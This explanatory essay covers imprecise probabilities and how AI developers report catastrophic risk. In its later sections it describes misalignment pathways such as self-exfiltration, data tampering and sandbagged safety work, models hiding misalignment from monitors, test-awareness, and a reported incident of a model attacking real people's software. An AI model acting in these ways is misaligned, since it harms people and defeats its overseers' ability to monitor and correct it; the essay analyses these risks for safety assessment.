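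The simplest example is *Markov's inequality*. Suppose the severity of an accident lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.001, and we want the highest possible probability that it is 0.5 or more. Owhadi and colleagues compare the problem to a seesaw that has to balance at the average. To put as much weight as possible at 0.5 or beyond, we place that weight exactly at 0.5, where it has the least leverage, and the rest at 0. If p is the probability of a severity of 0.5, the average is 0.5p, so p = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In general, the upper bound is the average divided by the threshold.

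The lower bound here is 0, because the severity could always be exactly 0.001. The verdict is "safe" if the acceptable probability is 0.01 and "undecided" if it is 0.001. If the average were 0.6, the probability of a severity of 0.5 or more would be at least 0.2, and the verdict would be "unsafe" at either level.

The admissible priors in this example are also non-dominated, because for every severity y above 0.001, at least one of them gives positive probability to exactly y. A search over all of them still ends at a prior that puts all its probability on two points. Owhadi and colleagues prove that a broad class of these problems reduces to a search over priors with a limited number of points, which a computer can carry out.

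The engineers' main example is a small steel ball fired at a steel plate, where "failure" means that the ball does not make a hole. They know the ranges of the plate's thickness, the angle and the speed, that these vary independently, and that the average hole measures between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres. A standard formula, which describes each input only by the largest change it can make to the result, puts the probability of failure at 66.4% or less. The sharpest bound from the same information is 43.7%, so a third of the original figure came from the looseness of the formula rather than from missing information. With the full formula for the size of the hole, a numerical search lowers the bound to 37.9%.

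In that last worst case, the plate has its greatest thickness with probability 0.379 and its least thickness otherwise, and the ball travels just too slowly to pierce the thicker plate. This helps the engineers decide what to study next, because learning more about the thickness should lower the bound, whereas narrowing the range of speeds or reducing the largest angle would not.

As always, the bounds hold only if the truth is among the admissible scenarios.

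### Imprecise probabilities in public reports

Some public bodies already publish ranges of probability, though they arrive at them by expert judgement more often than by optimisation.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes uncertainty on two scales, *likelihood* and *confidence*. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as a range of probabilities. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" means 90–100%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. A finding that something is "likely" therefore gives it a lower probability of about 0.66 but doesn't specify where in the range its probability lies. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Under the guidance, it should not be read as a probability.

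The two scales separate probability from confidence. A single number would not distinguish Lohn's two experts, who both say 0.25 but have very different amounts of evidence. An IPCC author may not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". If scientists understand a process poorly, the author describes the evidence and agreement, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement", without giving a probability or a level of confidence. Authors normally give a probability only when their confidence in it is high.

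Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to report on the tails of distributions, with explicit figures when there is enough information to give them and in words otherwise. The likelihood scale is too coarse for this because its lowest category covers an impossible event, a risk of one in ten million and a risk of one in 200.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted its probability scale from the IPCC's. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows an expert who cannot give an exact probability to say that it is "less than 5%". Assessors can also give a *probability bound*, such as a probability of less than 10% that average exposure to a substance exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. They can combine such bounds without knowing how the quantities are related. If the probability of exceeding one limit is below 10% and the probability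 of exceeding another is below 5%, the probability of exceeding at least one is below 15%.

In EFSA's guidance, an expert who gives a probability range expects that her exact probability would fall inside it if she took more time. Such a range is not quite a set of priors. It works for an expert who is short of time, but not for two experts who have taken all the time they want and still disagree about whether a route to harm exists.

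EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* asks assessors to state clearly the overall result for the uncertainties they quantified and to describe separately, alongside it, those they could not quantify. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that a range has no defined meaning without a stated probability.

*BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, an EFSA opinion on "mad cow disease", applied the guidance to a rare but serious harm. The working group modelled how much infectivity the gelatine from one infected animal's bones could contain. It then listed the sources of uncertainty outside the model, judged their combined effect by consensus, and stated its conclusions as probability ranges.

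## What frontier AI developers report about catastrophic risk

Unlike EFSA's working group, frontier AI developers seldom give probability ranges for the harm they assess. They usually describe the risk with a word such as "low", or say whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that the vast majority of safety case analyses for frontier AI are qualitative.

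### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

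A threshold describes what a model can do. Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires knowing how often someone would try to use the capability and how often the safeguards would fail. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two readers could fully accept that evidence and still give probabilities of a catastrophic attack that differ by a factor of a thousand. The word "sufficiently" also leaves the acceptable probability unstated.

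OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse at release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

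Feakins and colleagues compare the Critical Capability Levels in Google DeepMind's safety framework to the safety integrity levels that engineers set for protective equipment. Engineers assess the risk, then work out how much a protective function has to reduce it. The international standard IEC 61508 attaches numbers to these levels. For equipment that rarely has to act, the strictest level allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. Frontier AI has no industry standard that ties a capability level to such a figure.

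### "Very low" and "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic rates the risk itself, but in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act autonomously in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. For the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, it again called the risk "very low" but said it was higher than for previous models.

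These phrases rule out a risk of exactly zero, but they don't specify how far above zero it is. The summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described the alignment risk as "low", while a later section called it "very low". On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", this time as a considered judgement. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader cannot tell from the words alone whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

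The August report also worsened Anthropic's earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic had not noticed this gap when it gave the earlier rating, which therefore depended on a safeguard that was partly missing. Bishop and colleagues had this kind of error in mind when they argued that doubt about an accepted claim can account for most of the expected risk.

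Outside reviewers can disagree with a rating even when they have much of the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low, with access to some non-public material from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's report does not adequately support its rating and describes significant problems with its analytical rigour. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. A reviewer can find an argument for "very low" inadequate without having a better estimate, and a single word or number cannot express that position.

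METR later reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but made no redactions.

### How Anthropic's ratings combine

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains the formula behind the overall rating. Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, tampering with the training data of future models, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference with decisions in major governments. The total expected harm is the sum of harm through these pathways, harm through unlisted pathways, and harm from misalignment that somebody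 engineered on purpose.

Anthropic further divides the harm through the listed pathways by type of misalignment: already known, unknown and limited to certain contexts, or unknown and pervasive. For each type, the expected harm is the product of the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and the probability that the safeguards fail.

Anthropic has seen examples of misalignment, but it rates the resulting harm as low and expects its safeguards to stop most of it. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely to exist, but only "somewhat likely" to be stopped if it does.

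Probabilities expressed in words become less precise when multiplied. Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" to mean a probability anywhere from 1% to 30%. If three factors are each "unlikely" given the ones before, their product is between one in a million and 2.7%. The top of the range is 30 times the bottom for each factor, but 27,000 times the bottom for the product.

The formula has a separate term for harm through unlisted pathways, so it still accounts for scenarios that nobody thought of. Anthropic rates this term as low. The post calls the argument for that rating unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of other pathways. A careful search is some evidence that little is missing, but it doesn't determine how large the term should be.

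Much of the case also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If models could not hide misalignment, finding none would be good evidence that there is little of it. Suppose one reviewer gives hidden misalignment a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.002, and both think it would leave visible traces half the time. After a search finds nothing, their probabilities fall to about 0.11 and 0.001. By Bayes' rule, the odds halve for both reviewers, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. If they thought the model could hide every trace, the search would not change their probabilities.

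The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has likewise pointed out that priors heavily influence estimates of the likelihood of *scheming*, in which a model conceals aims that conflict with those of its developers. A reviewer whose prior is exactly zero would also stay at zero whatever the search found, unless it found evidence that she had considered impossible.

Anthropic's second line of defence against harm that starts inside the company is to detect a misaligned model's attempts and have staff respond. It expects that such a model would usually make several attempts, many of them where monitors can see them, and that the monitors would catch at least one. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of attempts and a model makes ten. The probability that all ten escape detection is about 3% if the misses are independent, but 70% if all ten exploit the same blind spot, which exists with probability 0.7.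 More attempts make detection more likely only if the monitor's failures do not all have the same cause.

Monitoring may also become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents, using the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

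### What the law asks for

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework uses "systemic risk" for the risks that both sets of rules cover. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, these are scenarios in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

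That definition sets a severity but no probability. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" and requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks, but it does not require a figure. Under the European code, developers estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimates can be qualitative, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. By contrast, the objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a number for both.

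### An attempt to calculate confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in part of a safety case. They applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to an existing argument that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. An assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then assigns a probability to each of its lowest-level claims and works up to the claims they support.

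The fragment they analysed concerns a new type of attack that AI makes possible. Its main claim is that the developer would detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this:

- Monitoring detects every such attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

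Each of the three smaller claims has a probability given its evidence and a separate probability that the evidence is relevant and sufficient. The step that joins the claims has its own probability, so the fragment has seven components.

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the seven probabilities. The product method multiplies them, which is correct if they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each probability from 1 to get a doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues used illustrative values, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three claims given their evidence. The product method gave a confidence of about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 1.

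Barrett and colleagues then found that reaching 95% would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of the seven components under either method, if all seven have the same probability. They consider this extremely difficult to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more components.

The methods give different results because they make different assumptions about dependence. For just the three claims with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, many priors fit those figures but differ in how often the claims fail together. The doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so if no two claims ever fail together, all three hold with probability 0.3. If the two stronger claims hold whenever the weakest one does, the probability is 0.6. These are the lower and upper probabilities over all the priors that fit the three figures, and independence gives 0.43. The sum-of-doubts method therefore already gives the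 lower probability over a set of priors, though its users do not describe it that way.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and team may support monitoring, updating and shutdown, so it is doubtful that these are independent. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because every additional claim that is less than certain lowers the result. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, which brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was meant to limit.

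To make the judgements easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as the experts in a *Delphi process*, where panel members give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Other people can rerun such a panel and check its reasoning, which is harder with human experts. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

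A 95% confidence in a safety case does not mean a 5% chance of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20; on the other days it may only drizzle. But the developer still needs what Bishop and colleagues call fall-back evidence, which limits the risk if the argument is wrong.

For new types of attack, such evidence may not exist. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer should assess the risk from each remaining doubt, including doubt about whether monitoring will catch a new type of attack. But nobody can credibly estimate the probability or severity of a type of attack nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which would mean arguing that the developer could cope with a surprise.

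### Would numbers improve a safety case?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wants developers to publish their numerical estimates of catastrophic risk. Readers could then at least tell whether two developers that both call the risk "low" mean the same thing.

Feakins and colleagues, writing from safety engineering, argue that writers on AI safety cases have borrowed the field's term but left out much of its method. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the test planes did not crash. AI safety cases usually concentrate on the moment of deployment and cover little of what was decided before or during training. A case written that way can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

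Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk from the whole life of a system. On this view, Greenblatt's complaint applies to how AI developers use safety cases, not to safety cases as such.

They doubt that many of the quantitative methods in safety engineering will work for frontier AI, and they identify a problem with the usual definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. If the severity of human extinction is infinite, even a negligible probability seems to make the risk infinite. A reviewer who gives extinction one chance in a trillion would then reach the same result as one who gives it one in ten. Only a reviewer who assigns extinction a probability of exactly zero could approve anything,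 so the decision would depend on whether reviewers agree about what is possible.

British safety regulation avoids this with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Judging whether the next safeguard is worth its cost is often easier than estimating the total risk, but it still requires at least a rough idea of how much the safeguard lowers the chance of harm.

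### How many experts answer zero?

The two groups whose estimates differed 250-fold in Lohn's brief took part in a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The study brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics, and asked them for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median was 0.25 in the concerned group and 0.001 in the sceptical one. After weeks of discussion, the medians had moved only to 0.20 and 0.0012. The typical sceptic thus accepted that such a catastrophe is possible but gave it a much lower probability.

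The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. When participants in the same study considered a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so no single prior could give it a higher probability.

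A median doesn't show how many respondents gave very low probabilities. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

A quarter of these researchers gave the worst outcome a probability of 0%, which is better read as an upper bound on the share who treat it as a null event. The true share could be much smaller, because someone who thinks the probability is one in a thousand may well write 0% when dividing 100 points among five boxes.

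Siniscalchi's definition of an implausible event suggests a better survey question, which is whether the respondent would pay even one dollar for a safeguard whose only effect is to prevent the catastrophe. Someone who has only rounded a small probability down to zero should pay, because the harm is so large, while someone who really assigns the catastrophe probability zero should refuse.

### When a model recognises a test

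Developers publish many precise figures, but most are rates of behaviour in tests. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator of AI systems, that reduced a measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Such figures apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there.

That assumption is becoming harder to defend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests may try to look harmless during an evaluation and then behave differently in deployment.

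A model can notice a test without acting on it, so Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for a link between noticing and acting. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the test results.

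Suppose an AI model passes 1,000 tests but suspects in 960 of them that it is being tested. A cautious analyst could count only the other 40. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 would then give an upper probability of harm in the next trial of 2/42, or about 0.05, which is about 24 times the 0.002 it gives when all 1,000 tests count. Adding more tests that the AI model suspects would not lower this figure.

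The error can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse when it believes nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated repetitions, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

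## Four ways to report the same risk, worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to report the risk from a new AI system in numbers instead of a word such as "low", but its four reviewers disagree. Each reviewer assigns a prior probability to four catastrophes the system might cause in the next year: misuse, an accident, loss of control, and a physics experiment gone wrong. At most one of these can happen in the year, so each reviewer's probability of any catastrophe is the sum of their four probabilities.

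| Reviewer | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control | Physics disaster | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0.0035 |
| B | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.013 |
| D | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 |

Someone has to choose the period. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that aviation sets its limits per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. They think a 12-month period might suit AI companies' business cycle, but it would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

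### The average

The shortest report is the equal-weight average of the four totals:

(0.0035 + 0.0002 + 0.013 + 0.002) / 4 = 0.004675

The average is about one chance in 214 per year, and Reviewer C's estimate accounts for 70% of it. The average would be the same if all four reviewers had estimated 0.004675, so a reader cannot tell from it that they disagree. Loss of control contributes 0.00275, more than any other scenario, although two of the four reviewers rule it out.

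### The interval

The developer could instead report the lower and upper probabilities of any catastrophe, which are 0.0002 and 0.013. The upper figure is 65 times the lower one, which reveals the disagreement but not what it is about. A and B differ mainly on how likely misuse is, while C differs from both on whether loss of control can happen at all.

A reader also can't tell from an interval alone how it should change with new evidence. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) compares two sets of priors for drawing a marble from a bag of 100. Under the first set, at most 50 marbles are blue and at most 50 are yellow. Under the second, there are exactly as many blue marbles as yellow ones. Both sets give the same lower probability and the same upper probability to every colour and combination of colours. But once we learn that the marble is blue or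 yellow, the lower probability of blue is 0 in the first set and 1/2 in the second.

### The full set

A third option is to publish the whole table of priors, with a summary of who rules out what.

| Scenario | Lower probability | Upper probability | Reviewers who give it zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0 | 0.003 | D |
| Accident | 0 | 0.002 | B |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0.01 | A and B |
| Physics disaster | 0 | 0 | All four |
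| Any catastrophe | 0.0002 | 0.013 | None |

Only the physics disaster is polar. Misuse, accident and loss of control each have a lower probability of zero, but every reviewer thinks that at least one of them could happen.

The upper probabilities of the separate scenarios add up to 0.015, which is more than the 0.013 for any catastrophe, because no single reviewer gives the highest figure for every scenario. A gives the highest for misuse, and C gives the highest for accidents and loss of control. The sum is a valid upper bound on the probability of any catastrophe, but not the lowest one that the priors support.

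The full table also helps the developer choose safeguards. Eliminating loss of control would lower the highest total from 0.013 to 0.0035, but if misuse were eliminated instead, C's total would still be 0.012. The developer couldn't work this out from either the average or the interval.

The zeros for the physics disaster show only that four people agree, and the table leaves out any scenario that nobody listed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that no one can fully list the relevant events for frontier AI. It suggests a structured exercise in which people repeatedly imagine plausible catastrophes and then assign losses and probabilities to them. The developer could also add a row for "anything else", though the reviewers would have little to base their figures on.

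### One threshold, three verdicts

Suppose the developer will accept a probability of catastrophe of at most 0.005 per year.

| Method | Figures to compare with 0.005 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.004675 | Pass |
| Worst case | 0.013 | Fail |
| Unanimity | 0.0035, 0.0002, 0.013 and 0.002 | None, because C disagrees with the others |

The system passes only narrowly when the estimates are averaged. If C's weight rises from 25% to 28% and the other three share the rest equally, the average exceeds 0.005. A fifth reviewer who agrees with C would raise the average to 0.0063, while one who agrees with B would lower it to 0.0038. The worst case depends only on C, not on the weights, and without C the system would pass by all three methods.

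Dividing the threshold among risks can also change the verdict. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later adopted a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If our developer splits 0.005 equally among misuse, accidents and loss of control, each gets a limit of about 0.0017. The average for loss of control, 0.00275, then exceeds its limit, even though the overall average passes.

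The three methods can give different verdicts only when the threshold lies between the lowest and highest totals. A limit of 0.005 is very lax by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. All four reviewers' totals are far above that range, so a developer with a limit in that range would fail whichever format it used.

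A developer could also report the average and allow for uncertainty by setting a stricter limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms. If the limit is 0.0025, the average exceeds it, but a reader still can't see which disagreement justified the margin. Koessler and colleagues also think risk estimates are too unreliable for thresholds to determine decisions on their own. Crossing a threshold might instead require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more evaluations. A split among reviewers could trigger the same steps.

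### Adding an unknown severity

So far there are only five possible outcomes, including no catastrophe, so any set of priors is dominated. Now suppose C can say only that a loss of control would kill between 1,000 and 8 billion people. We treat severity as continuous and replace C's prior with a family of priors. For each severity s in the range, one prior gives probability 0.01 to a loss of control with exactly that severity. No measure dominates the new set, by the same counting argument as for the jamming machine.

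The upper probability of loss of control is still 0.01. Under the prior for severity s, the expected number of deaths from loss of control is 0.01 × s per year. The greatest severity is 8 billion deaths, so the worst case is 80 million expected deaths per year. If the greatest severity were one million deaths, the worst case would be 10,000 per year, with the same upper probability.

C could average over the severities instead, but would have to choose the weights. The expected number of deaths is about 40 million if every number in the range is equally likely, and about 5 million if every order of magnitude is equally likely.

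The worst case of 80 million does not depend on the lack of a dominating measure, because counting deaths in whole numbers makes the set dominated and leaves the worst case unchanged. Some knowledge of severity would lower it. Suppose C judges that a loss of control would kill at most one million people on average. The worst-case expected number of deaths is then 10,000, even if the range extends to 8 billion. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a loss of control with at least a billion deaths is at most 0.01 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000.

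### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes a fourth format, from *Dempster–Shafer theory*. Arthur Dempster introduced the theory in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, explain that an analyst can assign a *mass* to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. The masses sum to 1. The *Belief* in an event is the total mass of the groups that lie entirely inside it. Its *Plausibility* is the total mass of the groups that overlap it.

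On Lohn's half-seen die, "star" has a mass of 1/6, "blank" has 2/6, and the three hidden faces give "star or blank" a mass of 3/6. The Belief in a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6. Lohn writes certainty for, certainty against, and ignorance as the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Leaving out the ignorance and rescaling the rest gives a single probability of 1/3 for a star, while splitting the ignorance equally between star and blank gives 5/12.

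Triplets can show what a disagreement is about. Lohn points out that the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' probability of 0.001, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 0.25. The groups would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn expects that their Beliefs do differ, judging from the arguments each group found convincing, but the study did not include the questions needed to measure this.

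*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) uses the term *credal set* for all the priors compatible with a given belief function. For example, a belief function can express C's uncertainty about severity as a single mass of 0.01 on the whole range from 1,000 to 8 billion deaths. The credal set contains a prior for every exact severity in that range, so a single mass can represent a non-dominated set of priors.

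Every Belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of priors, but Halpern shows that the converse is false. The four reviewers provide another counterexample. "Misuse or accident" and "misuse or loss of control" each have a lower probability of 0.0002, but each scenario alone has a lower probability of zero. A matching Belief function would need a separate mass of 0.0002 on each pair. The Belief in any catastrophe would then be at least 0.0004, but B's total is only 0.0002.

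### Combining two experts

Lohn considers two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Suppose first that they count the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and we combine them by multiplication:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

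*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so both Belief and Plausibility are 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

The results change if the experts meant something else by the remainder, or if the analyst treats each expert as 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
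|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule gives 0.042, lower than either expert's estimate, because it treats the experts as independent sources, each with strong evidence against catastrophe. Reviewers who have all read the same developer's report are not independent. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which with equal weights takes the geometric mean of their masses and rescales. For [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], this gives about 0.17, four times the result of Dempster's rule.

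This also explains why Lohn warns against always reading Belief and Plausibility as bounds on probability. A combined Belief function still has a credal set, but that set may contain neither expert's own prior. Under Dempster's rule, the set contains only 0.042, a figure neither expert gave.

### When every scenario has a sceptic

Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when sources assign zero probability to different possibilities. Sentz and Ferson recount an example by Lotfi Zadeh in which one doctor gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while another gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Each doctor's zero eliminates the other's main diagnosis, so the rule gives a brain tumour a probability of 1.

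The four reviewers' priors cause the opposite error. D assigns zero probability to misuse, B to accidents, and both A and B to loss of control. Dempster's rule and logarithmic pooling therefore both give catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, although every reviewer considers some kind of catastrophe possible. If the reviewers had reported only their totals for any catastrophe, logarithmic pooling would give about 0.002 and Dempster's rule about two in 100 billion, so the answer depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the scenarios.

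Yager's rule assigns the conflict, 0.0186, to the whole scenario space. Every scenario, including the physics disaster that all four reviewers ruled out, then has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.0186, so the result no longer shows which scenario was polar.

Sentz and Ferson advise analysts to consider a conflict's relevance as well as its size. Here the conflict is less than 2% of the total mass, but it contains all the probability that anyone gave to catastrophe. They also describe *mixing*, a rule that averages the masses. For these reviewers, mixing with equal weights gives 0.004675 again.

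Treating each reviewer as only 30% reliable prevents a single zero from eliminating a scenario. Dempster's rule then gives catastrophe a Belief of about 0.002 and a Plausibility of about 0.24. Nearly all of the Plausibility comes from the possibility that all four reviewers are unreliable, which has a mass of 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The physics disaster also gets a Plausibility of about 0.24. That is reasonable if the reviewers' agreement is such weak evidence, but the figure mostly reflects the analyst's choice of 30%.

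### What the experts would have to answer

The reviewers' priors do not contain the information that Lohn's format needs. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Whatever remains after those two answers is ignorance. If an expert has already given a true probability, one further question is enough, such as what fraction of the necessary information she has.

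Suppose B and C both say they have a tenth of it. Lohn's conversion then turns B's 0.0002 into a Belief of 0.00002 and a Plausibility of 0.90002, and C's 0.013 into a Belief of 0.0013 and a Plausibility of 0.9013. Their probabilities differ 65-fold, but their Plausibilities are nearly the same because ignorance contributes 0.9 to each.

A limit of 0.005 on Plausibility would therefore be extremely strict. A developer would need evidence against catastrophe with a mass of at least 0.995, leaving at most 0.005 for ignorance and evidence in favour combined. Lohn acknowledges that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and expects these to motivate more aggressive policy. But almost any unprecedented technology would have a high Plausibility of catastrophe until someone had studied it closely, so the figure is a poor guide to which technologies to restrict first.

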